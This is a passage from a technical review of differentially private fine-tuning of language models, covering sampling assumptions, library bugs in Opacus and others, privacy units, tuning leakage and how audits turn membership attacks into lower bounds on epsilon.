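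A better bound for shuffling would partly solve this problem, but general theorems have not yet helped much. *Scalable DP-SGD* tried an existing bound on the privacy gained from shuffling and found that it was often no better than assuming a fixed order. In their first paper, Chua and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound from their worst-case example is exact for one epoch. Annamalai and colleagues attacked the same example and, with enough runs, matched the lower bound but never exceeded it. They suggest that it might be possible to turn it into an upper bound. Proving the conjecture might make a numerical accountant for shuffling possible, but the accountant would still have to estimate a high-dimensional integral. The limit that Ertan and van Dijk proved for low-noise training is also only a lower bound on leakage, so it cannot certify a smaller ε. *Privacy Amplification Without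 Independence* still described tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem in September 2026.

### What developers use

In 2024, Chua and colleagues reported that most implementations of DP-SGD used some form of shuffling. Opacus, a PyTorch library, was a notable exception. It offered Poisson sampling, but this worked well only when the software could quickly access any record. The output of TensorFlow Privacy's reporting function included a reminder that ε was calculated under the assumption of Poisson sampling.

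According to Feldman and colleagues, recent large-scale private training of language models uses Poisson sampling with padding and a maximum batch size. One example is VaultGemma, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in 2025. But Ertan and van Dijk say shuffling is still the default in modern training systems, including most practical implementations of DP-SGD.

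## Where the training code departs from the privacy proof

Training on shuffled data departs from the first step of DP-SGD, the random draw of a batch. Mistakes in the later steps can weaken the privacy guarantee even more. The accountant takes σ, q and the number of steps as given, so it returns the same ε whether or not the code clips each example's gradient and adds the right amount of noise.

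### Clipping the batch instead of each record

Clipping only the average gradient of a batch, as ordinary training code often does, removes most of the privacy protection. Suppose the code averages 100 gradients, clips the average to length C, and adds noise with standard deviation σC/100. That noise would be correct if each gradient had been clipped before averaging. But here one extreme record can reverse the clipped average, changing it by 2C instead of C/100, so the noise is 200 times too small. A planned σ of 0.65 is effectively 0.003, yet the privacy accountant still returns an ε of about 4.4.

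The developer could restore the guarantee by making the noise proportional to 2C. But larger batches would then lose their main advantage in private training, which is that they reduce the noise in the average.

Invalid numbers can also get past clipping. Software represents the result of an undefined calculation as NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison with NaN is false, so a test for whether a gradient is too long never triggers. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* found that Meta's Opacus library mishandled both NaN and infinite inputs. If one record's gradient is NaN, the whole sum becomes NaN, and added noise cannot hide that. Text enters a language model as whole numbers, so a NaN would have to come from an overflow inside the network.

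### Adding too little noise

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, examined the official code for backpropagation clipping. The method's claimed accuracy on handwritten digits was 98.9% at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a result about 30 times better than the state of the art. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added. An attack based on the loss of that image had a true-positive rate of 4.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.17%. These rates imply with near certainty that ε was at least 2.79.

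The code divided by the batch size at the wrong step. It averaged the loss over the batch, so each record's gradient was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code then allowed each of these smaller gradients a norm up to the full clipping threshold, but calculated the noise as if clipping had come before the division. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The true ε is probably far above 2.79, since a simple loss attack gives only a lower bound. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate.

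Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They recommend a simple check, which the faulty code failed. If one record can supposedly change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records cannot be longer than B times s.

Gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in chunks to save memory, can cause the same error. Training code often divides each chunk's loss by the number of chunks. If there are ten chunks and the code applies that division when calculating the noise but not when setting the clipping limit, the noise is ten times too small.

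Splitting a batch across several devices can also result in too little noise, because the variances of independent noise add, not the standard deviations. If each of four devices adds noise with standard deviation σC/4, the total is σC/2, half the σC used in the privacy accounting. Each device should add σC/2 instead. For the clinic's run with batches of 1,000, this mistake would reduce σ from 1.20 to 0.60. By the approximation used earlier, μ would rise from 1 to about 3.9, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ from about 4.4 to more than 20.

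### Layers that mix records

Clipping limits a record's influence only if the record affects no gradient but its own. Batch normalisation, common in image models, breaks this condition because it rescales each example using the mean and variance of the whole batch. Adding one record then changes every gradient in the batch. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP* puts the limit on one record's influence at the clipping norm C times the batch size. With batches of 100, a noise multiplier σ of 0.65 would act like 0.0065. The reply calls this limit a gross overestimate, but a developer would need to prove a smaller limit before using it.

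Most language models instead use layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately and so avoids this problem. But some losses for training text-embedding models mix records, because they compare each text with the others in its batch.

### Imperfect random numbers

The proof assumes perfect Gaussian noise, but a computer can produce only a finite set of values. Suppose a program rounds its noise to the nearest 0.1 and then adds it to a sum that is 0 without the target and 0.05 with it. An output of 0.35 is possible only if the target is present, so an attacker who sees it knows the target was included. Adding precise noise first and rounding the total afterwards would be safe, because processing a private result does not weaken its guarantee. Real software rounds much more finely, but it still leaves gaps between possible noise values. Annamalai and colleagues note that automated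 privacy proofs can miss this flaw because they assume the underlying language adds noise correctly.

Predictable or repeated noise is worse. If a training job crashes and restarts with its original random seed, it may add the same noise to two different updates. Anyone who sees both updates can subtract one from the other to remove the noise completely, but the accountant would still report the planned ε.

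### Running the code on neighbouring datasets

Testing a whole training run with attacks takes a lot of compute, and a successful attack does not show which line of code is at fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes Re:cord-play, a "grey-box" method that examines the program's internal workings instead.

The tester marks the functions that add noise, then runs the program on a small dataset. The tool saves each marked function's input and output, along with the state of the random number generator. The tester then adds or removes one record and runs the program again. On the second run, the tool makes each marked function return its earlier output, regardless of its new input, and restores the saved random state afterward.

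In a correct program, the private data can affect later steps only through those noisy outputs. With the outputs frozen, the settings, the order of operations and every other intermediate value outside the marked functions should be identical in both runs, so any difference reveals a leak. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ by more than the program declared. In the paper's example, a program doubles a count but adds only enough noise for a change of 1. Adding one record changes the doubled count by 2, so the tool flags the error after two runs.

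If the tester doesn't trust a noise function, a slower version of the tool runs that function many times on both recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss. Neither version can prove that a program is correct, because a fault may appear only with certain datasets and the tool relies on the tester to mark the settings that should stay the same.

The researchers audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. Most of the faults were in software for producing synthetic tables. For example, the MOSTLY AI engine could run two noisy procedures on the same column, each using the full budget, and count only one, so the true cost was 2ε when it reported ε. Two libraries had faults that affect the training of simple models:

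- SmartNoise cleaned its data to limit outliers, then computed a covariance matrix from the original data. One extreme record could have unlimited influence on that matrix, which its logistic regression uses.
- Diffprivlib, from IBM, used only the lower limit of a feature's range when setting the noise for linear regression, so the noise could be zero. Its logistic regression also took the list of possible labels from the private data, which reveals whether anyone has a rare label.

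For DP-SGD, the main fault was in Opacus, which divided the noisy gradient sum by a number calculated from the exact size of the private dataset. The audit found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, which also implement DP-SGD. It stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so it was not a complete search.

The researchers reported the faults to the libraries' maintainers under a 60-day embargo. Their February 2026 paper lists no repairs. According to the paper, a similar problem in Opacus had been reported more than two years earlier and was still unpatched.

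### Dividing the noisy sum

The standard analysis of DP-SGD stops at the noisy sum and treats the division that follows as harmless later processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that this is wrong if the divisor depends on the private data. With N records and sampling rate q, they distinguish three divisors:

- the expected batch size, Nq, which Abadi and colleagues used in the original DP-SGD
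- the expected batch size rounded down, ⌊Nq⌋
- the number of records actually drawn, |B|

Opacus has used all three by default, according to the version table in their paper.

| Opacus version | Default divisor |
|---|---|
| 0.12 and 0.13 | \|B\| |
| 0.14 and 0.15 | Nq |
| 1.0 to 1.5.4 | ⌊Nq⌋ |

According to the paper's introduction, the change to ⌊Nq⌋ came in version 1.5, but the paper's tests also treat version 1.0 as rounding down. Developers can turn the division off by setting the library's loss reduction to "sum" instead of "mean".

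Dividing by a fixed public number cannot weaken a guarantee, because anyone could do it without the data. But if adding a record changes the divisor from Nq to (N + 1)q, the noise in the average also shrinks, by a factor of N/(N + 1). An attacker can measure the noise level from the update, since every trained weight carries its own independent sample of the noise. With n weights, the relative error of this measurement is about 1/√(2n), and the change to be detected is about 1/N. Over T steps, the noise level alone therefore gives the attacker

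μ ≈ √(2nT)/N.

The accountant's ε does not depend on the number of weights, but this leak grows with its square root.

### Evidence for the leak

Wang and colleagues audited single updates from four published training methods, using datasets of four and five images. In all four, the measured leakage exceeded the standard guarantee. Adding a fifth record reduces the noise level by 20%, which is easy to detect in a model with more than 20,000 weights. They also chose a high σ of 10, which makes the claimed guarantee very strong and any excess easier to see. These audits confirm that the leak exists, but they don't show that it matters in practice, because nobody fine-tunes a model on four records. Wang and colleagues say their auditing method takes too much computation to use on large datasets.

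For larger datasets they rely on theory, and the guarantee they can prove is weaker than the standard one. They call this a potential violation. They establish an actual violation only for q = 1, when every record is in every batch. They acknowledge that an invalid proof for one step does not by itself show that the ε for a full run is numerically wrong.

When the divisor is Nq, the violation occurs at any sampling rate. Suppose every record except the target has a gradient of zero. The update then contains only noise in every direction except that of the target's gradient. An observer can tell from the level of that noise whether there are N records or N + 1, regardless of which records were in the batch.

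The size of the leak still depends heavily on N. One of the calculations uses a standard set of 60,000 images and a model with about 1.5 million weights. The formula above gives a μ of only about 0.03 for one step, so the noise level can raise the TPR at most about 1 percentage point above the FPR. However, this is more than the standard guarantee allows at low sampling rates.

### The effect in a fine-tuning run

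The clinic's run with batches of 100 uses 10,000 conversations and 1,000 steps, and its reported guarantee is equivalent to μ = 1. If the run adapts a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank-16 LoRA (about 131,000 weights) and the code divides by Nq, the noise level alone leaks μ ≈ 1.6 to an attacker who sees every update, which already exceeds the whole reported guarantee. A more typical run might adapt 64 such matrices, which would raise μ to about 13 and let the attacker tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly.

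Rounding down makes the leak either much larger or zero. For the clinic, Nq is exactly 100. If one patient withdraws, it becomes 99.99, which rounds down to 99. The noise level then changes by 1% instead of 0.01%, and a single update to a single matrix is enough to detect the change. With 10,050 conversations, adding or removing one leaves the rounded divisor at 100, so this leak disappears and the standard guarantee holds. At q = 0.01, adding a record changes the divisor at only one dataset size in every hundred. Differential privacy has to hold at every size, but most developers would not have a dataset of a size where this leak occurs.

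This also explains a disagreement about large datasets. In the earlier report on Opacus, the accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 on a small dataset where the audit measured about 2.5, but the report found no gap for large datasets. Wang and colleagues respond with a dataset of 140,199 records at q = 0.005, where adding one record changes the divisor from 700 to 701. By the same formula, 200 steps then give μ ≈ 4.6 for a model with 26,010 weights. They chose a size at which the divisor changes, and this leak would not exist at most other sizes.

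Dividing by the actual batch size |B| causes a different leak, because the noise level then reveals how many records were in each batch, which Poisson sampling is supposed to hide. In the shuffling example, the target's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1. A batch of 100 therefore sums to −100 without the target and −98 with it, so an attacker who knows the batch size looks for a change of 2 instead of 1.

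The same thing happens when software draws random batches of a fixed size, because including the target pushes another record out of the batch. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that fixed-size batches need exactly twice the noise of Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. For q = 0.001, σ = 0.8, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.80 with Poisson sampling and 12.98 with fixed-size batches. A large model trained with the divisor |B| could come close to the second figure in the worst case, though real gradients rarely align as that case requires.

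### What the attacker learns

The divisors Nq and ⌊Nq⌋ reveal only information about the dataset's size. An attacker can use this to determine whether the target's record was included only if they already know exactly how many other records there are. A stranger who thinks the clinic has roughly 10,000 patients could measure the noise and work out that the dataset contained 10,000 conversations rather than 9,999, but could not tell whether a given patient's conversation was among them.

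Many developers publish the size of their dataset. An attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was included, and who knows all the others, can then count those and compare the total with the published size, without using the model. Strictly speaking, publishing the exact size breaks a privacy guarantee defined by adding or removing one record.

The division causes no problem if neighbouring datasets have the same size. For example, a blank record that still counts towards N can replace the target. The accountant's usual ε is valid for that comparison. It limits what the model reveals about the content of a patient's conversation, and about whether a known position in the dataset holds that conversation or a blank. A developer who treats the dataset's size as public can report this guarantee, but should state which kind of neighbouring dataset it covers.

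Many developers fine-tune language models with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying all the gradients by the same factor at every step scales both equally, so the weights move almost as before. An attacker who sees only the weights therefore learns almost nothing from a divisor of Nq or ⌊Nq⌋. Adam does not cancel the effect of dividing by |B|, because |B| varies from step to step.

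With plain gradient descent, releasing only the final model also weakens the attack. The attacker has one measurement per weight instead of one per weight per step, so at the noise level in the 64-matrix example, μ falls from 13 to about 0.4. Even the lower figure assumes the attacker can separate the noise from what the model learned.

### Repairing the divisor

The simplest fix is to choose the divisor before looking at the data and never change it. The clinic could always divide by 100, even if a withdrawal makes the expected batch size 99.99. Chua and colleagues note that adjusting the learning rate can offset any such scaling, so training does not suffer.

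The sampling rate, q, needs the same care. In the code quoted in the Opacus forum thread *The Opacus example, train batch size vs sampling rate*, the user sets q and the program multiplies it by the dataset's length to get the batch size. In the tutorial discussed in another thread, *What is the sampling rate of the image classifier with DP*, the user sets the batch size and the software calculates q. Both use the exact length of the private dataset. Lebeda and colleagues make this point about DP-SGD in general and suggest estimating the size privately, which they consider a small detail under Poisson sampling.

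Adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to the clinic's count would increase ε by 0.1, and the result would be within 30 of the true number about 95% of the time. The clinic could then set both the divisor and the sampling rate from the noisy count. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* recommends that libraries require users either to supply a public dataset size or to use a private estimate like this one and include its privacy loss in ε. Opacus had adopted neither option by version 1.5.4, the latest that Wang and colleagues examined.

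## What the reported budget leaves out

A correctly computed ε limits how much one record can affect one training run. The reported ε stays the same even if a patient has many records in the data, the developer trains many times before choosing a model, or the pre-training data already includes the patient's words.

### Chunk, document or person

Text can be divided in many ways, so the developer decides what counts as one record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that in most private fine-tuning, a record is a sequence of tokens. Suppose the clinic cuts its conversations into chunks of 256 tokens and trains with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per chunk. A conversation of about 1,000 tokens fills four chunks. Removing it changes the dataset by four records, so the conversation has a weaker guarantee than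 each chunk.

To find that guarantee, apply the definition of differential privacy once for each removed record. Each application multiplies the probability by e^ε and adds δ, and it also multiplies every δ added before it. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, give the result for k records:

ε for the group = kε

δ for the group = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

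With k = 4, ε rises to 8 and δ rises to 10⁻⁵ × 2,980/6.39, or about 0.005. With 10,000 conversations, that δ would permit a program that publishes about 50 of them. When k is 7 or more, δ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

The formula has to hold for every private procedure, so its bound is looser than the one for Gaussian noise. If every chunk is in every batch, four chunks can shift the sum of the gradients four times as far as one, so μ is four times as large. The pair (ε, δ) = (2, 10⁻⁵) corresponds to μ ≈ 0.5 for one chunk, so μ ≈ 2 for the four-chunk conversation. At ε = 8, δ is then about 0.0005, a tenth of the formula's value.

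| Privacy unit | Chunks | General formula | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk | 1 | ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| One conversation | 4 | ε = 8, δ ≈ 0.005 | 10 |
| A patient with three conversations | 12 | no guarantee | 43 |

The number of records per person can vary far more in real datasets. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote two of the 240,173 training records and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A per-email guarantee protects the median sender reasonably well but the most prolific hardly at all. Treating each sender as one unit gives both the same ε, but the guarantee still doesn't cover what other senders wrote about them.

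### Repeated text

The same arithmetic applies when one piece of text appears several times. If a clinic's files contain four copies of a referral letter, a per-document guarantee limits the effect of each copy separately, so the letter's contents have only the guarantee for a group of four. Removing exact duplicates solves this for whole documents, but not for an email signature that appears under a hundred different messages.

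Paraphrases are harder to find and can leak just as much. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of fictional authors, then asked the models which genre each author wrote in. They also added paraphrases to make the dataset two and four times as large. At the same ε, the models trained on the larger datasets revealed more genres on average, and the results varied more between hyperparameter settings. With the fourfold dataset and ε = 8, some settings produced a model that revealed more than 80% of the genres, while models from other settings revealed few. Each paraphrase counted as a separate record, so the reported ε did not limit the combined effect of all the versions of a profile.

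### Training with a guarantee for each person

Developers have two main ways to obtain a guarantee for all of one person's data, which researchers call user-level differential privacy.

- Example-level sampling keeps ordinary DP-SGD. The developer caps each person's contribution at k records, samples and clips the records individually, and adds enough noise to protect any group of k.
- User-level sampling draws people instead of records. For each person drawn, the software averages the gradients of several of their records and clips that average to length C. It then sums over people and adds noise. Each person now plays the part of one record, so the usual accountant gives ε per person.

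The first method used to look much worse because developers used the general formula to convert the per-record guarantee into a per-person one. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, replaced that formula with an exact calculation. In the worst case, all k of a person's gradients point the same way. The attacker's noisy measurement from one step is then centred on the number of that person's records in the batch, which follows a binomial distribution. When ε is computed directly from this distribution, it grows almost in proportion to k in their examples, while under the general formula it grows exponentially. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, say earlier work added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

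Lowering the cap k discards more data, but raising it forces the developer to add more noise to protect the few people with the most records. Charles and colleagues found that a cap near the median number of records per person worked well. That was about 128 for posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and 16 for a set of news articles grouped by website.

User-level privacy can reduce accuracy a lot. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on the Enron emails and measured perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, where lower is better).

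| ε per sender | Example-level sampling | User-level sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No noise | 19.53 | 18.64 |

The two methods' results barely differ, but both are far from the result without noise. Part of that gap would also appear with a per-email guarantee. The gap was smaller on a dataset of book summaries with each book as the privacy unit, where user-level sampling gave a perplexity of 27.0 at ε = 8 and 24.1 without noise.

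Charles and colleagues compared the methods on a larger scale, with a model of 350 million parameters and 342,477 Stack Overflow users. On this data, user-level sampling did at least as well as the other method in every setting, and its advantage was largest at small ε and large compute budgets. On the news articles, it did better in many settings but not all. Both methods improved on the pre-trained model.

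These experiments compare algorithms and do not certify the stated ε. The privacy accountant assumed random sampling, but the software shuffled the data instead. For the news articles, the privacy calculation also assumed ten times as many websites as the dataset contained.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

The definition of neighbouring datasets also changes ε for the same run. Adding or removing a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm C, but replacing one can change it by 2C, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) uses 2C to set its noise.

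In the clinic's run with all 10,000 conversations in every batch, ten steps and σ = 3.16, μ is 1 for adding or removing a conversation, and ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For replacing a conversation, μ is 2 and ε is about 10 at the same δ. A developer who knows only the add-or-remove ε and δ can treat a replacement as one removal and one addition, which doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. The result is ε ≈ 8.8 at δ ≈ 0.0008. Pradhan and colleagues show that this conversion is looser than computing ε for replacement directly.

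The relevant ε depends on what the attacker already knows. The smaller ε, for adding or removing a record, limits how well an attacker can tell whether a patient's conversation was in the data at all. But a patient's employer may already know that the patient used the clinic and want to learn which of two diagnoses the conversation contains. The employer is then choosing between two possible records, so the relevant ε is the one for replacing a record. Most software, including Opacus, calculates the ε for adding or removing one.

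Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the difference shows up in practice. They designed pairs of records with opposing gradients, trained models on one record or the other, and tried to tell which record each model had used. The measured leakage exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record but stayed within the ε for replacing one. The software had correctly calculated the first ε, but that figure does not limit leakage when one record replaces another.

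### Choosing hyperparameters on the private data

Before training, a developer must choose a learning rate, a batch size, a number of steps and a clipping length. Most developers try many combinations on the private data and keep the best model. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, report that it is still common to tune exhaustively and count the privacy loss from only one run. Hu and colleagues, citing earlier practice, also counted only one run after trying 60 combinations for each of their Llama-2 settings.

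One reason for leaving out the privacy loss from tuning is that counting every run raises ε so much. If the clinic trained 60 versions with μ = 1 each and added up their privacy losses as though it had published all of them, the total μ would be √60, or about 7.7, and ε would be about 62 instead of 4.4. Another reason is that a single number, such as a learning rate, seems unlikely to reveal much about anyone.

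The choice of a training setting can reveal information about the data used to tune it. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier without privacy on 40 synthetic points, varying one setting that controlled the penalty for misclassifying points. Raising the setting made accuracy worse, but after they added eight outliers, accuracy was highest when the setting was around 8. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. The example is contrived, but it shows that tuning without privacy can leak information even when the final training run is private.

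If a developer runs exactly m trials, each with a privacy loss of at most ε, the total privacy loss can reach mε even if only the best model is released. Suppose a poor score in each trial is e^ε times as likely when the target's record is in the data. The best score is poor only when all m scores are poor, which is e^(mε) times as likely with the record.

Papernot and Steinke avoid this by making the number of trials random and secret. A poor best score is then weaker evidence, because there may have been only one trial. Building on earlier work by Liu and Talwar, they prove that if each trial has budget ε and δ = 0, the whole search has a budget of 3ε when the number of trials is drawn from a geometric distribution and 2ε when it is drawn from a logarithmic distribution, regardless of the expected number of trials. For Gaussian noise, the total budget grows slowly with the expected number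 of trials. They say that ε "may double or even triple", and suggest that developers who find this prohibitive state ε both with and without tuning.

The theorem has conditions that ordinary tuning often breaks. The developer must pick each combination at random, without looking at earlier results, and must either score the models on separate data or count the privacy loss from scoring them on the training data. *How to DP-fy ML* notes that many developers instead use Bayesian search, where each trial depends on the previous ones. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites a finding that, for a moderate number of candidates, adding up the privacy losses of all the trials with Rényi accounting often gives a smaller ε than Liu and Talwar's method.

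Xiang and colleagues measured the leakage from tuning image classifiers with a random number of trials. In their most realistic test, the developer trained on ordinary images and picked the model with the lowest validation loss. In the harshest test, the target was the only possible training record, and the attacker also chose the rule for picking the best model. In both tests, the attacker saw every update of the winning run and controlled the target's gradient.

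| ε of one run | Proved bound with tuning | Measured, realistic selection | Highest measured, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 4.68 |

The last column shows that tuning can leak more than the ε of one run allows, so the ε of one run is not a valid guarantee for the whole process. The extra leakage is much smaller than the general theory permits, and Xiang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for DP-SGD.

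A second set of tests, in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025), measured leakage from the released model alone. The researchers fine-tuned image classifiers with differential privacy, choosing hyperparameters on either the training data or separate data from the same population. They found no statistically significant increase in the success of membership attacks when they used the training data. The uncounted privacy loss is therefore probably a minor risk for a typical patient, but both sets of tests used image models, and neither provides the missing proof.

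A developer can avoid the additional privacy loss from tuning by choosing hyperparameters on public data or by training only once. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) takes the second approach, with a method intended to remove the need to tune the learning rate.

### Text already in the pre-training data

The ε for fine-tuning bounds the difference between two runs that start from the same pre-trained weights. Suppose a patient once posted an account of their illness on a public forum, and the developer of the base model scraped it. The patient later repeats the account to the clinic's doctor. Removing that conversation from the fine-tuning data leaves the forum post in the base model, so an attacker may be able to extract the account whether or not the conversation was included, even with ε = 0.

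Developers accept this limitation because public pre-training helps so much. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that privately fine-tuning large pre-trained language models reduces accuracy only modestly. The benefit of pre-training is clearest for images. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a best accuracy of 39.4% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for models trained privately from scratch at ε = 8. A model pre-trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

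Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models "privacy-preserving", because the pre-training data has "absolutely no privacy". They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that its guarantee is intact, because the number came from a document posted online years earlier. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did memorise his number. GPT-2 also learned from text that people never chose to publish, including a transcript of a private group chat about sensitive political topics. The participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

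Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can spread published information much further, so the harm doesn't come only from the original publication. They compare this to collecting someone's scattered personal details and posting them in one place. They also doubt that explaining the guarantee better would be enough, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. They propose pre-training on carefully curated text or on data whose owners have consented, but leave open whether such models would be as useful.

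Everyone in this argument agrees on what ε covers. A developer who writes "ε = 8 for the clinic's conversations" makes a true and fairly clear claim, but "a private model with ε = 8" can lead to Peter W.'s misunderstanding. Private pre-training, as with VaultGemma, also provides a guarantee for the pre-training text, with its own ε and privacy unit.

Tramèr and colleagues also question whether the accuracy gains would carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10, a popular "private" test set, also appears in ImageNet, a common "public" one, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned most of the task. Later work they cite weakens this objection, because private fine-tuning after public pre-training came close to the best non-private accuracy on chest X-rays, although that study had no model trained from scratch for comparison.

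Some researchers now check for overlap between the pre-training and fine-tuning data. Before pre-training their model, Charles and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the fine-tuning text from the pre-training data, then removed every page from the same web addresses. This rules out the forum-post problem for most records, but *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations* finds that membership attacks on fine-tuning data work better the more similar that data is to the pre-training data, even with no overlap.

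### Repeated releases and published checkpoints

Each new training run on the same data adds to the total privacy loss. If the clinic retrains every month with μ = 1 and publishes each model, a patient whose conversation stays in the data for a year has a combined μ of √12, or about 3.5. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that is an ε of about 20, although the clinic correctly reports 4.4 for each release. Starting each run from the previous month's weights doesn't reduce the total. Losses also add up across organizations, so two companies that fine-tune on the same conversations can each report a correct ε without knowing the combined one.

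Publishing a run's intermediate checkpoints does not increase ε, because the accountant already computes ε for an attacker who sees every update. Choosing the best checkpoint using public data does not increase it either. Choosing by score on the private training data uses that data again, so it needs its own share of the privacy budget. Checkpoints from abandoned tuning runs count as separate releases.

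### Cleaning the data without noise

Privacy accounting starts from the dataset that enters training. If the developer prepared that dataset from raw files, the reported epsilon applies to the raw records only if adding or removing one of them changes at most one prepared record. Some common cleaning steps break this rule.

Deduplication software may go through a list and keep each record unless it closely resembles one already kept. Suppose record B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other. With A in the raw data, the software keeps A, drops B and keeps C. Without A, it keeps B and drops C. Removing A from the raw data therefore removes both A and C from the prepared data and adds B, a change of three records. The reported ε covers a change of only one, and longer chains of similar records can make the effect larger.

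A rule applied to each record separately does not weaken the guarantee. For example, deleting anything that looks like a phone number from one person's record does not change anyone else's. If the guarantee is per person, the rule can use all of that person's data, so Chua and colleagues could keep each sender's longest emails without weakening the guarantee for anyone else.

Statistics computed from the whole dataset need more care. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the clipping length on the private data is common but not private. They recommend estimating the median number of records per person with an algorithm that adds noise. Developers rarely describe these steps, so Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) include pre-processing and hyperparameter tuning in the disclosure form they propose in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*.

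## How an audit turns an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

Even with a correct privacy calculation and a full disclosure form, the guarantee depends on code that few outsiders can check. A privacy audit tests that code by attacking the trained models and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's success.

### Training with and without one record

In a survey of 45 papers on auditing, Annamalai and colleagues credit Jagielski and colleagues with bringing the most popular method to DP-SGD. The method works as follows.

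1. Choose a dataset and a target record. The target is usually a canary, a made-up record designed to stand out, such as an image with the wrong label or a string of unlikely words.
2. Train many models on the dataset with the canary and equally many without it, using fresh randomness each time.
3. Score each model, for example by its loss on the canary, and answer "member" if the score passes a fixed cut-off.
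4. Count the hits (correct "member" answers) and the false alarms.
5. Put confidence limits on the two error rates.
6. Find the smallest ε that allows those rates.

The last step rearranges the definition of differential privacy. Since TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The mirror-image limit gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor uses whichever bound is larger.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on each side and gets 20 false alarms and 300 hits. The FPR is 2% and the TPR is 30%, so the first formula gives ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. The second gives only about 0.3. A δ of 10⁻⁵ doesn't change either result at this precision.

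The estimate of 2.7 is a point estimate and may be too high by chance. To get a 95% lower bound, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each rate and use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits for a proportion. The true FPR could be as high as 3.07% and the true TPR as low as 27.2%, so the lower bound on ε is ln(0.272/0.0307), or about 2.2. Most of the drop from 2.7 comes from the FPR, because 20 false positives are too few to measure the rate precisely.

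The number of models tested limits the lower bound, even when the attack is perfect. If an attack on 1,000 models per side makes no errors, the true FPR could still be 0.37% and the true TPR 99.63%, so the lower bound on ε is about 5.6. An audit of this size could not refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the code added no noise. Refuting it would take a perfect attack on about 11,000 models per side.

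Few developers can afford to fine-tune a language model thousands of times. Annamalai and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the number of runs an audit needs. Pillutla and colleagues put several canaries into each run and needed a few hundred runs. Nasr and colleagues needed only two runs, because their auditor sees every update and treats each training step as a separate trial.

The choice of cut-off can also make the bound less reliable than stated. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* reports that many auditors try several cut-offs on the same models and publish the best resulting bound. The best of many noisy results is partly due to luck, so the stated 95% confidence no longer holds. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the cut-off on separate models or by dividing the allowed error by the number of cut-offs tried. With 100 cut-offs, the second remedy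 would lower the bound in the example from 2.2 to about 1.8.

The paper recomputed published audits with valid methods and got lower bounds that were 5% to 93% smaller. The uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical ε up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. According to the paper, the problem went unnoticed because most audit bounds are so far below the theoretical ε that an inflated one still looks plausible.

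### Many canaries in one run

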